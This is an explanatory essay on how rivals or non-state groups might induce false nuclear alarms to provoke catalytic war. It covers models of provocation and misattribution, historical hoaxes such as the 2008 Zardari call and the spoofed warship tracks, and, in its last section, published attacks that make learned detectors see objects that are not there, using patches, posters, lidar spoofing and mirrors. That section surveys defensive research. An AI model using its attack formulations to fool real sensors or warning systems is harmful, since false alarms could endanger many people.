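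The extremist does harm even by doing nothing, because B can then infer that A's leader is probably not a weak moderate. The leaders who remain possible are less likely to choose peace, so B becomes somewhat more hawkish than if the extremist did not exist. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark. Both leaders are worse off with an extremist around, whether or not a provocation occurs.

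The trick fails when *μ* is larger than *d*, because a moderate then prefers to back down when facing a hawkish opponent. Any message that made B more hawkish would make A more dovish, the opposite of what the extremist wants. Which case two nuclear rivals resemble depends largely on their weapons, because vulnerable forces raise *d*, just as they raised the cost of waiting in Schelling's argument.

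A promise between the two leaders to ignore provocations would prove little, because each would want the other to be dovish whatever they intended to do themselves. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak at home. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a large enough political reward for responding makes the hawkish outcome the only one possible after a provocation, under some technical conditions.

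The article's main examples come from India and Pakistan. According to the article, Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI, sponsored the militants who attacked the Indian Parliament in December 2001. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face it. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, Indian officials distinguished the ISI from Pakistan's civilian government, which they thought was not involved, but tension still rose. These cases support the claim that a provocateur can raise tension without hiding. They are weaker evidence that a provocateur can start a war, because neither led to one.

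Unlike the extremist's public message, which works because each leader knows the other has seen it, a false alarm inside a warning centre is secret, so at first it changes only the warned state's beliefs. The same spiral could begin once the blamed state sees the warned state's forces go on alert. A foreign instigator would also know much less about the leaders than the extremist in the model does. Baliga and Sjöström find that an extremist who doesn't know how the home leader will react gains most from provocation when tension is already high, and that in calm times the attempt may leave the home leader peaceful and the opponent hostile. This is another reason to expect an attempt during a crisis.

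### Blaming the usual suspect

In 2010 William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said that "a missile comes with a return address, a computer virus generally does not." Somebody who breaks into a warning system to fake a missile attack can make it appear to come from another country.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, analyse what a victim should do when it can't be sure who attacked it. In the paper's model, one defender faces several possible attackers, at most one of which gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees evidence that may raise a false alarm, miss a real attack, or point to the wrong attacker. The defender gains from retaliating but suffers if it hits an innocent state.

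Suppose that retaliation is worth 25 to the defender whether or not it hits the culprit, and that hitting an innocent state costs the defender 100. Retaliation then has a positive expected value only if the defender is more than 75 per cent sure of the culprit. If the innocent state could hit back hard enough to raise that cost to 1,000, the defender would have to be more than 97.5 per cent sure.

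How sure the defender can be about who caused an incident depends on the suspects' reputations as well as on the evidence. Suppose a notorious state causes 45 incidents, and the evidence points to it each time. A quieter state causes ten, and in five of them it successfully plants evidence against the notorious state. The evidence then points to the notorious state 50 times and is right 45 times, or 90 per cent. The defender retaliates against the notorious state all 50 times, including the five when that state did nothing. If the notorious state reformed and caused only five incidents, the same evidence would be right half the time. The defender would then retaliate against neither state, and the probability that the quieter state was responsible when the evidence pointed to the notorious one would have risen from 10 to 50 per cent.

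The quieter state therefore prefers its neighbour to be aggressive. Baliga and colleagues show more generally that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack more too, because their attacks are more likely to be blamed on it. Alexander Wolitzky, one of the three, told MIT News that always retaliating against Russia and China would give North Korea and Iran "impunity to engage in cyberattacks". In their model, other things being equal, an impostor will imitate the state that is most aggressive and easiest to detect, identify and copy. For nuclear warning, that suggests the warned state's main enemy, whose missiles its analysts know best.

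Better evidence can weaken deterrence. In one of the article's examples, Iran becomes better at noticing Israeli cyberattacks but mistakes many of them for Saudi ones. It can no longer trust evidence against either country, so it stops retaliating. Israel had used 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia half, but both now use all of them. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in the model, because the defender takes the remaining warnings more seriously. A rival that causes false alarms to discredit warnings would have the opposite effect.

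The best policy is to commit in advance to retaliating firmly when the evidence is clear. When the evidence is ambiguous, the defender may do better to hold back even more than it otherwise would. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* makes the practical case, warning that a heavy response to every cyberattack risks hitting the wrong party and escalating. In the model in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022), a defender that attributes attacks imperfectly may still deter them by signalling that it can retaliate. Launch on warning leaves a leader little time to follow any of this advice.

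The 2020 model leaves out the motive that matters most here, because its attackers don't care whether the defender punishes somebody else. An impostor in the model plants false evidence to escape punishment, and does equally well if the defender does nothing. The instigator of a catalytic war needs the defender to attack the wrong state. If the defender thinks two states are equally likely to be the culprit, the instigator may be safe, but there will be no war. The instigator has to make the defender nearly certain that a state that did nothing is responsible, which is much harder than creating doubt.

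### Two weeks to unmask a false flag

The cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shows how long a false flag can last. American authorities concluded that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, carried out the 9 February attack and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion. North Korea was a natural choice because it already had a reputation for such attacks, including one on Sony Pictures. *The Washington Post* reported the American conclusion on 24 February, fifteen days after the attack.

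The officials may have reached their conclusion earlier, and a newspaper report doesn't prove a case to other governments. But even a much faster investigation would not have helped a president who had ten minutes to respond to a missile warning. The instigator, however, has to avoid identification permanently, so two weeks of successful deception would not save it from the penalty in the inequality.

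Other cases took longer. For more than a year Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for the failure of centrifuges at their Natanz nuclear plant. The cause was malicious software called Stuxnet, which European researchers, not the Iranians, discovered. In the mid-2000s investigators traced a series of intrusions into American systems, known as Titan Rain, to China. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that they could not rule out rogue Chinese civilians or another country as the source.

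Sometimes a victim wrongly blames a country it already suspects. In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and an investigation called Solar Sunrise at first attributed them to Iraq. The United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The timing and an address in the Gulf were enough to make Iraq look guilty, so an instigator who waited for a similar moment would need less forged evidence to shift the blame.

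These were all intrusions into ordinary computer networks, and none involved nuclear warning. An induced false missile alarm would be easier to expose in some ways. No warheads would land, so the warned state would soon know that something had deceived its sensors, whereas the Iranians did not know for a year that anybody had attacked them. Few people could fake such an alarm, so there would also be few suspects. But if the alarm did start a war, much of the evidence and many of the investigators might not survive it.

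### Blaming both sides at once

If a false alarm deceives only one side, the blamed state knows that it has done nothing, has seen no alarm of its own, and can spend the available minutes trying to convince the other side. The Modern War Institute article describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the instigator removes this advantage by targeting both states and leading each to believe that the other is responsible.

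In the article's fictional example, a non-state group runs a cyber operation against two rival states, using manipulated data, false signals and a flood of social media posts. Each state thinks the other is behind it. One concludes that an attack is coming and strikes first. The other, which has done nothing, sees this as unprovoked aggression. The article argues that leaders in a crisis would be inclined to assume the worst about each other and would investigate less carefully.

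The added danger is that the two alarms can reinforce each other. If the leader in the payoff table becomes 40 per cent sure that the other side is about to attack, the leader waits, because the threshold for striking is 50 per cent. If the other side has received no alarm, its forces stay where they are, and the leader's belief falls. If it has received one too, it starts dispersing bombers and sending submarines to sea. The first leader sees this, becomes 55 per cent sure, and strikes. The instigator can therefore cause a strike by frightening both sides only a little, because each side's precautions seem to confirm the other's alarm.

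A double-sided attack, which gives both governments false warnings, is more dangerous than a single false alarm that is equally persuasive, but harder to carry out. The instigator has to get into two warning systems, or at least into the information two governments rely on, and keep the timing consistent. If each deception independently has a 10 per cent chance of working, both will work only 1 per cent of the time. If the plan failed, two intelligence services would be looking for the culprit, each with its own evidence.

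Each government would also know that it had not done what the other accused it of, a fact the instigator can't forge. If they believed each other, they could work out within minutes that somebody else was responsible. But a state preparing a real attack would deny it in the same words. Comparing the raw data from both warning systems would be more convincing, but it would show each side in detail how the other's system works, which neither would want to reveal to a rival.

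## Has anyone caused a false alarm on purpose?

Yes. In November 2008 a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan sent up armed fighter jets. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to a fake news story by pointing out that Pakistan has nuclear weapons. Since then, someone has faked the positions of warships on public maps, and Russia has flown thousands of cheap decoy drones at Ukraine.

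The caller and the story deceived people without involving any sensor. The false ship positions corrupted data that people consult. The drones are real objects that radar detects correctly, but a defender may mistake them for a more serious threat.

### A call from the foreign minister

Gunmen attacked hotels and other places in Mumbai on 26 November 2008, and suspicion soon fell on militants based in Pakistan. Late on 28 November, with one hotel still under siege, a man calling himself Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister, telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story a week later, Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller said India would take military action unless Pakistan acted at once against those behind the attacks.

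Pakistan sent the air force chief's plane to bring its foreign minister back from a visit to Delhi. The air force went to its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. One security official told reporters that tens of thousands of troops might move from the Afghan border to the Indian one. The alarm lasted about 24 hours. A diplomat with knowledge of the calls told Reuters that Dawn's report was true.

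The deception was exposed after Pakistani officials appealed to Washington for help. *The Unfinished Crisis*, a Stimson Center study of American diplomacy after the attacks, reports that Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, tried to ring Mukherjee but could not reach him. The delay was innocent, but it seemed to confirm the false warning, and she began to wonder whether he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When she got through, he denied having called Zardari and asked whether he would be in Calcutta if he were preparing for war.

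Pakistan had a procedure that should have stopped the call. Staff were supposed to take down the number and the message, consult the foreign ministry and the Indian high commission, and then ring back. Dawn's sources said the staff skipped all of this because tension was so high. In Washington, the State Department's operations centre screened out a call to Rice from somebody claiming to be Mukherjee, and the White House did not put a suspicious call through to President Bush. The Stimson Center reports that the man who rang the White House was the one who had deceived Zardari, while a State Department official only guessed that he had also tried Rice. Calling back on a known number checks the call through a channel that the deceiver doesn't control, much as a second kind of sensor checks a missile warning.

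Who made the call is still in dispute. On 6 December Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that officials had verified it and that the caller ID showed an official number at the Indian foreign ministry. Dawn noted that she avoided saying whether the caller was Mukherjee. India told the Americans that nobody had called from the ministry and hinted that someone had manipulated the caller ID. Mukherjee said in a statement reported by Dawn that he had made no such call.

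India then gave conflicting accounts of the call. According to leaked American cables reported in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, an Indian foreign ministry official told US diplomats on 1 December that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. India's national security adviser contradicted her the same day, and she corrected herself on 3 December. The American ambassador concluded that Mukherjee did not make the call, and suspected that the official had inferred it from talking points prepared in case Zardari rang. Her mistake came after the alert was over. Had she made it on 29 November, Washington would have had what looked like independent confirmation, from India itself, of a threat that India never made.

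A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* reported that unnamed investigators blamed Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant imprisoned in the Pakistani city of Hyderabad over the 2002 murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. In their account, he used a smuggled mobile phone with a British SIM card and first rang Mukherjee's office, claiming to be Zardari. Indian officials told him the minister would be in touch and began to check. Sheikh then rang Zardari and the head of Pakistan's army. The investigators thought the Indian number displayed in Islamabad came from India's own attempt to verify the call.

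This explains the Indian caller ID, but the account has gaps. The army's spokesman said he couldn't believe that such a call had reached the army chief. Intelligence agencies supposedly raided the jail on 29 November and found more than a dozen SIM cards, yet a week later a government minister was still defending the claim that the call came from an Indian number, perhaps because nobody had told her about the raid. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, also names Sheikh as the caller.

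Dawn reported that Sheikh wanted to heighten tension between the two countries, whereas Bisaria suggests that he may have been relieving the boredom of prison. If Dawn is right, this was close to an attempt at catalytic war, because a non-state instigator told one nuclear power that another was about to attack it, but on Bisaria's account it was a prank. Either way, Sheikh was already in prison for murder and had little to lose. Dawn could not establish whether he acted alone.

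India and Pakistan had time to sort this out because the caller threatened an attack in the near future, not that missiles were already in the air. American officials heard that war would start the next day, but they had good reason to doubt it. A former White House official told the Stimson Center that Washington was confident India had made no such threat, and that the task was to calm the Pakistanis down.

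### A headline and a nuclear reminder

On 20 December 2016 a website called AWDnews published a fake story under a headline in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan in a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. It was a poor forgery. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) pointed out that the first paragraph attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who was no longer the minister. According to NDTV's *Pak Defence Minister Reads Fake News, Threatens Israel With Nuke Strike*, the same site carried a headline about Clinton staging a military coup against Trump.

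Three days later Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry answered the next day that the report was entirely false. Asif deleted his message, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *Fake News, Real Consequences*. In The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*, a retired Pakistani ambassador complained that Asif should have consulted the foreign ministry first.

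Finding the source took almost two years. Reuters' *How Iran Spreads Disinformation Around The World* (2018) linked AWDnews to more than 70 websites that spread Iranian propaganda in 15 countries. All of them shared material or registration details with an online agency that gave Tehran as its headquarters. Reuters could not determine whether the Iranian government was behind the sites. Asif learned of the Iranian link only when Reuters reporters contacted him.

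The Modern War Institute article overstates this episode by presenting it as a modern twist on catalytic nuclear war. Neither Dawn nor Reuters mentions any change in the readiness of Pakistan's forces, and the invented threat was conditional on a deployment that Pakistan could choose not to make. There is also little sign that anyone was targeting Asif. AWDnews published in four languages and drew about 12,000 visitors a month when Reuters examined it. It looks more like a propaganda site whose story happened to reach a careless minister.

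Few people will bother to trace a false story that fools nobody important, unlike a failed attempt on a warning system. A website can therefore publish hundreds of such stories, and one may reach an important reader by chance.

Asif was defence minister again in June 2025, when Israel was striking Iran, and this time he issued a denial. An AI-generated video showed an Iranian general saying that Pakistan had promised to retaliate against Israel with nuclear weapons on Iran's behalf. Viewers spotted the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator. A second rumour, citing an unverified Israeli television report, was that Pakistan had told Washington the same thing. Dawn's *Disinfo on nuclear backing for Iran swiftly dispelled* credits quick denials by Asif and the foreign minister with helping to avert escalation. The article names no government that had acted on either rumour, so there is little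 reason to think the denials prevented a war.

### Warships that never left port

Ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio to avoid collisions. Shore stations and satellites collect these automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts, and websites plot them on public maps. Analysts were used to real ships transmitting impossible positions, such as the middle of Antarctica. Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes a new problem: plausible tracks of ships that apparently hadn't transmitted anything.

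Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the environmental groups Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, first noticed yachts shown hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, even though the shore antennas that had supposedly picked up their signals had a range of about 60 miles. The yachts were competitors in a simulated race, and somebody had fed their invented positions into a public tracking site.

On 4 and 5 February 2021, ship-tracking data showed nine Swedish warships on manoeuvres in the Baltic, but the Swedish navy said they weren't there. Bergman identified a pattern common to the false broadcasts and searched the worldwide data for it. He found it in the tracks of nearly 100 warships between August 2020 and July 2021, almost all from NATO countries or their allies. He confirmed the forgery for 15 of them, from seven countries, by finding satellite images that coincided with the tracks. None of the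 ships was where its track put it. When the same ships were transmitting normally, the images did show them in the reported place, which rules out the possibility that the satellites had simply missed them.

One false track put the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth off Ireland with five other large warships, although photographs showed them in port elsewhere. Other tracks, some confirmed as false and some only suspected, looked like provocations because they showed 11 warships from NATO and its allies entering Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or the disputed waters around Crimea. One apparently put the American destroyer USS Roosevelt four nautical miles inside Russian waters, though Bergman had no satellite image to check it against.

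The most delicate case came in June 2021. On 18 June, public ship-tracking maps showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate leaving Odessa, in Ukraine, and approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed both ships still at the dock. Five days later Defender did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Later that month the maps showed USS Ross, an American destroyer, about five miles from the Crimean coast. The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* reported within hours that a webcam showed her in port, and the US Navy later confirmed that she had been there.

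Russia's response on 23 June was to Defender's actual presence, not to the earlier false track. In the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, Britain's defence ministry said the false positions had had no "operational impact" on the carrier group, but warned that such manipulation could lead to a serious incident. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said in the same report that warships would never use AIS in times of tension and war. Navies have their own radars and do not need a public website to find a destroyer. Bergman worried more that the tracks would support a false story about where warships had been. Defender was broadcasting her real position off Crimea. If she had kept silent, somebody could have published a track that showed her closer to the shore or manoeuvring aggressively.

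Nobody has identified the forger. *The UK and Russia as Aggressor and Defender*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, notes that analysts usually associate this kind of forgery with Russian electronic warfare. It suggests the motive was either mischief or an attempt to build up evidence of hostile intent before the June confrontation. Anders Puck Nielsen of the Royal Danish Defence College told Euronews in 2021 that he suspected the forgery was a message to the crews that Russia knew what they were up to. Bergman said he didn't know who was responsible. Two of the ships with suspected false tracks were Russian, and appeared to enter Ukrainian and Polish waters. This is only weak evidence against a Russian forger, who could easily have added two Russian ships.

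Whoever was responsible probably inserted invented messages into the data stream after the point where a receiver would have picked up a signal, rather than transmitting false signals to an antenna. The suspect positions came only through shore stations, never through satellites, and one station in Poland supposedly picked up a ship more than 300 miles away. However, some of the positions did come from stations within normal range, and Bergman could not establish how the messages were inserted.

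### Drones built to draw fire

In Ukraine, the deception comes from a known enemy during real attacks. Russia sends cheap drones, mainly the Gerbera and the Parodiya, among its Shahed strike drones to overload Ukraine's air defences. A Gerbera costs $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed-136 $50,000 to $70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*.

The decoys work by using up the defenders' capacity. Suppose a raid has 100 drones, 40 of them decoys, and the defenders can stop 80 but can't tell the decoys from the strike drones. On average they will stop 48 strike drones and 32 decoys, and 12 strike drones will get through. If Russia had sent only the 60 strike drones, the defenders could have stopped them all. At $2,500 each, the 40 decoys would cost $100,000, no more than the price of two Shaheds.

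Forty per cent is a realistic share for decoys among the drones Russia launches at Ukraine. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counted 5,131 launches that December, 3,065 of them strike drones and the rest decoys. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives 5,059 launches for February 2026, about 63 per cent of them Shaheds and most of the others decoys. An open-source analyst cited in Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) put the decoys at 30 to 40 per cent in May.

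The most recent figures are harder to interpret because they count decoys together with older Shaheds. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports the Ukrainian General Staff's count for 22 to 28 November 2026. Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, and Ukraine shot down or jammed nearly 1,600 of them. Ukraine destroyed 77 per cent of the 1,126 fast jet-powered Shaheds and stopped 91 per cent of the other drones. Decoys were only in the second group, so they made up at most about two-fifths of the week's launches. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculates that 255 jet Shaheds escaped, against roughly 70 of the other drones. Some of the slower drones that Ukraine stopped were decoys, and Russia may want the defenders to spend their effort on those.

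Russia has made it dangerous for defenders to identify harmless drones and let them pass. Rushton (2026), in *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*, reports that, according to Ukraine's military intelligence, a new version of the Gerbera decoy, the Gerbera-2, carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres. A defender who recognises a Gerbera can no longer assume it is unarmed. Frontliner also reports that few civilians now respond to alerts set off by drone swarms. A rival might hope to cause this kind of fatigue with false alarms, though here most of the drones are armed and the alerts are usually right.

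These decoys show that thousands of cheap objects at a time can pass for dangerous ones against an experienced defender, but not that anyone can fake an attack with nothing in the air. A radar that detects a Gerbera has detected a real aircraft coming from Russia, and any error is in identifying its type. A raid made up entirely of unarmed decoys would fully qualify as an induced false alarm, but weekly and monthly totals would not reveal one.

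### Quick to expose, slow to trace

Leaving Ukraine aside, people found out that an alarm was false much sooner than they found out who had caused it.

| Case | Time until somebody showed it was false | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 telephone call | About a day | Unnamed investigators named a prisoner a year later |
| 2016 news story | A day after the minister's reply | Reuters traced it to a Tehran-based network almost two years later |
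| USS Ross off Crimea, 2021 | Hours | Unknown |

In each case, a source that the instigator didn't control exposed the deception: Mukherjee himself, Israel's defence ministry or a harbour webcam. None of them would have done so within the ten minutes or so that an American president might have for a decision. The warned state also couldn't use a camera to confirm that a distant country had not launched its missiles, as the webcam confirmed that a destroyer was in port. It would need its own sensors or would have to trust the blamed state's word.

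The two cases in which a government reacted also suggest that timing matters more than the quality of the forgery. A telephone call, unsupported by documents or data, put an air force on alert two days after a massacre. In a quieter month, a written story containing a nuclear threat led to one message on Twitter. Two cases are too few to prove anything, but they fit the expectation that an instigator would wait for a crisis.

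None of these episodes reached a nuclear warning centre. The best-known false nuclear alarms, including those of 1979, 1980 and 1983, were accidents. In the 1960s, the CIA's Project Palladium put phantom aircraft on Soviet radar screens, but it did so to study the radars, not to simulate a nuclear strike. The public cases therefore include no example of anyone deliberately making a warning system report a nuclear attack.

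All of these cases are public because somebody exposed them and then talked, so they can't establish that nobody has tried. A state that caught a faked missile launch would have good reason to say nothing, since an announcement would show the instigator how far the deception had got. If its officers took the fake for a malfunction, the state itself would not know.

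## Can a learned classifier be made to report an attack that is not there?

Researchers have used printed paper, laser pulses and mirrors to make learned classifiers report stop signs, cars and other obstacles that did not exist. Almost all of them tested the kind of software that cars use, at distances of a few metres, and many knew exactly how that software worked. A classifier in a missile-warning system would probably share the basic weakness, which comes from combining thousands of numbers at once to reach a decision, but an outsider would find it much harder to exploit.

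### Moving an input across the boundary

A classifier is a mathematical function. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and returns a label. In *Security Matters*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) describe the usual arrangement. The software computes a score *f*ⱼ(*x*) for each possible label *j* and chooses the highest:

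*F*(*x*) = the label *j* with the largest *f*ⱼ(*x*).

An adversarial example is an input *x*′ that is close to *x* but gets a different label, so that *F*(*x*′) ≠ *F*(*x*).

Suppose a classifier sorts flashes of light by brightness and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is three times the brightness plus four times the duration, and the classifier labels any flash that scores above 50 an "attack". On a chart of brightness against duration, the decision boundary is a straight line. A harmless flash with a brightness of 6 and a duration of 5 scores 38.

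| Change to the flash | Brightness | Duration | Size of change | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5 | 0 | 38 | Harmless |
| As bright as possible | 10 | 5 | 4 | 50 | Harmless |
| Longer | 6 | 8.1 | 3.1 | 50.4 | Attack |
| Brighter and longer | 7.5 | 7 | 2.5 | 50.5 | Attack |
| Brighter but shorter | 8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 38 | Harmless |

The size of a change is the straight-line distance the flash moves on the chart. The shortest way across the boundary is to raise brightness and duration in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as their weights in the score. A change of 2.5 in that direction crosses the boundary, but a change of 2.5 in a random direction crosses it only about one time in eleven.

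Real classifiers have far more inputs and a curved boundary, so an attacker searches for the right direction by computer. The program works out how much the score of the desired label would rise if each input number rose slightly. It then shifts all the numbers a little in the helpful direction and repeats the calculation until the label changes. In symbols, the attacker chooses a change *δ* to

maximise log *p*(*t* | *x* + *δ*), while keeping ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

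Here *x* is the original input, *t* is the label the attacker wants, *p* is the classifier's probability for that label, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. The logarithm makes the arithmetic easier without altering which change is best. Li and colleagues list several ways to measure ‖*δ*‖, including straight-line distance, the largest change to any one number, and the count of numbers changed.

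More inputs help the attacker. If a score adds or subtracts 3,072 numbers, changing each number by 0.01 so that every change pushes the score the same way moves it by about 31. If each number instead goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.55. The deliberate changes therefore move the score about 55 times as far as random changes of the same size.

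Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured a gap of this kind in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They trained neural networks, the most common kind of learned classifier for pictures, to tell apart pairs of categories such as aeroplanes and cats, using pictures made up of 3,072 numbers each. For a typical pair, small computed changes made the network misclassify about 90 per cent of the test pictures. They then tried 2,000 random changes, up to five times as large as the computed one, on each of those pictures. Fewer than 3 per cent changed label even once.

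Ordinary glare or interference will therefore rarely cause this kind of mistake, and a classifier could work for years without making it. Engineers who test a warning classifier by adding random noise could approve one that a deliberate attacker can fool.

### Making something appear

An instigator needs the classifier to report an object that is not there. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) calls this an appearing attack and distinguishes it from a hiding attack, in which the software misses an object that is there. As in military deception, most of the research concerns hiding. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), for example, a single printed patch made a detector miss virtually everything else in the picture. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches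 that stopped surveillance software from noticing them.

A detector locates and labels the objects in a scene. One called YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and considers five boxes in each, or 1,805 in all. For each box it estimates how likely the box is to contain an object, and how likely that object is to be, say, a stop sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked this detector in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, using a version that reported an object whenever the product of the two estimates was above 0.1. They could create a false sign by pushing a single box above that threshold, whereas hiding a real one meant pushing every box below it.

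Making the detector see a sign that was not there was less reliable in practice than hiding a real one. Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of a printed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within ten feet. YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video. They called this result preliminary because they had spent much less time on it than on hiding. The success rate depended heavily on the sticker's size, its surroundings and the camera's movement.

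Zhao and colleagues did better with a poster 60 centimetres square, filmed with ordinary phones. On a cloudy day a detector reported a stop sign in more than 98 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Viewed straight on, the poster worked in over 80 per cent of frames out to 25 metres, but on a sunny day its success fell quickly beyond 15 metres. It worked best at short range and narrow angles, whereas the same team's attacks that hid real signs worked best at long range and wide angles. A camera captures less detail at a distance, which makes a real sign harder to recognise and a false one less convincing.

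That pattern works against an instigator who has to create a false object in front of a distant sensor. It may not hold for every hiding attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a printed patch that reduced a detector's accuracy lost much of its effect as the camera moved from 0 to 9 metres away. But no result here suggests that false objects become easier to create with distance.

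The strongest recent test of printed false objects comes from Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, which describes posters that look like road surface to a driver and like a vehicle to a car's cameras. A moving car sees a poster from many positions, so the researchers looked for a design that works on average across all of them:

choose *δ* to maximise the sum, over many scenes *x* and positions *s*, of log *p*(*t* | *R*(*x*, *δ*, *s*)).

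*R*(*x*, *δ*, *s*) is the picture of scene *x* with the poster *δ* at position *s*. The formula adds a sum to the earlier one and replaces the limit on size with a limit on how different from a road the poster may look.

In 2,000 computer-generated attempts on each of six detectors, the posters made the detector report a vehicle that was not there 37 to 63 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues then printed one on banner fabric and filmed it. It produced a false detection in 49 per cent of frames in sunlight, 28 per cent in shade and 20 per cent indoors.

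In some ways, these rates overstate how well the attack would work. The researchers trained the detector for the printed test themselves, so they knew it completely. They also counted any detection in which the software was more than 10 per cent confident, and a warning system could set a much higher threshold. As they point out, driving software is likely to dismiss an object that shows up in only one or two frames. If the software required an object to appear in at least six frames out of ten, and each frame were an independent try, the sunlit poster would succeed about 36 per cent of the time and the indoor one about 0.6 per cent. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so successes come in runs and the true figures would differ, but requiring an object to persist hurts a weak attack much more than a strong one.

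The experiment most like surveillance from above failed in the field. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, RAND and Georgetown University, 2022) tested attacks on detectors that find vehicles in aerial and satellite pictures. On a computer, the patches caused many false detections. The researchers then printed patches up to four feet square, put them on the roof of a Jeep and along its route in the Californian desert, and filmed the scene from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in which a patch worked.

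Close-up phone pictures of the same patches did produce false detections, so the printing was not obviously at fault. Hartnett and colleagues blame scale. At the resolution of the satellite pictures used to design it, one patch would have been 48 metres wide on the ground, about 40 times the width of the printed version. In one computer test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size removed its effect.

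They conclude that adversarial examples are not a serious threat to overhead detectors, "at least not with current models and attack methodologies". That is a fair conclusion from one modest experiment. The team worked on a single desktop computer and designed only one patch to tolerate changes in size, and that design did not help. A state could spend far more. Still, the failure shows that a patch that works perfectly on a computer may do nothing outdoors, and the team learned this only by testing it in the desert.

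### False echoes

Many cars also carry lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their reflections to map nearby objects as a cloud of points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that an attacker can spoof lidar because false pulses arrive through the same channel as real reflections and the sensor accepts them.

Learned software at first made this kind of spoofing harder. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers replayed false pulses at the lidar system of Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The false points entered the sensor's data, but the learned detector never reported an obstacle because a crude cluster of points did not look enough like a vehicle. The team then computed where to put the points. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports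 the team's claim that the improved attack could succeed 75 per cent of the time. The false obstacle appeared 2 to 8 metres from the car, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021).

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), however, simple clusters of false points placed 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle consistently fooled three other detectors, and the attackers did not need to know how those detectors worked. Whether a learned classifier resists simple tricks seems to depend on the classifier.

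An attacker can also use mirrors instead of lasers, without any calculation about the software. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested mirrors placed in front of a car moving at 8 kilometres an hour, and six of them produced a dense cluster of points roughly the size and shape of a real vehicle. This is closer to a decoy than to an adversarial example, because it imitates a vehicle rather than exploiting a quirk of the detector.

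A high success rate in lidar spoofing does not always mean a false object appeared. The attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average, compared with 23 per cent for an older method, but it was meant to make a vehicle misjudge its own position.

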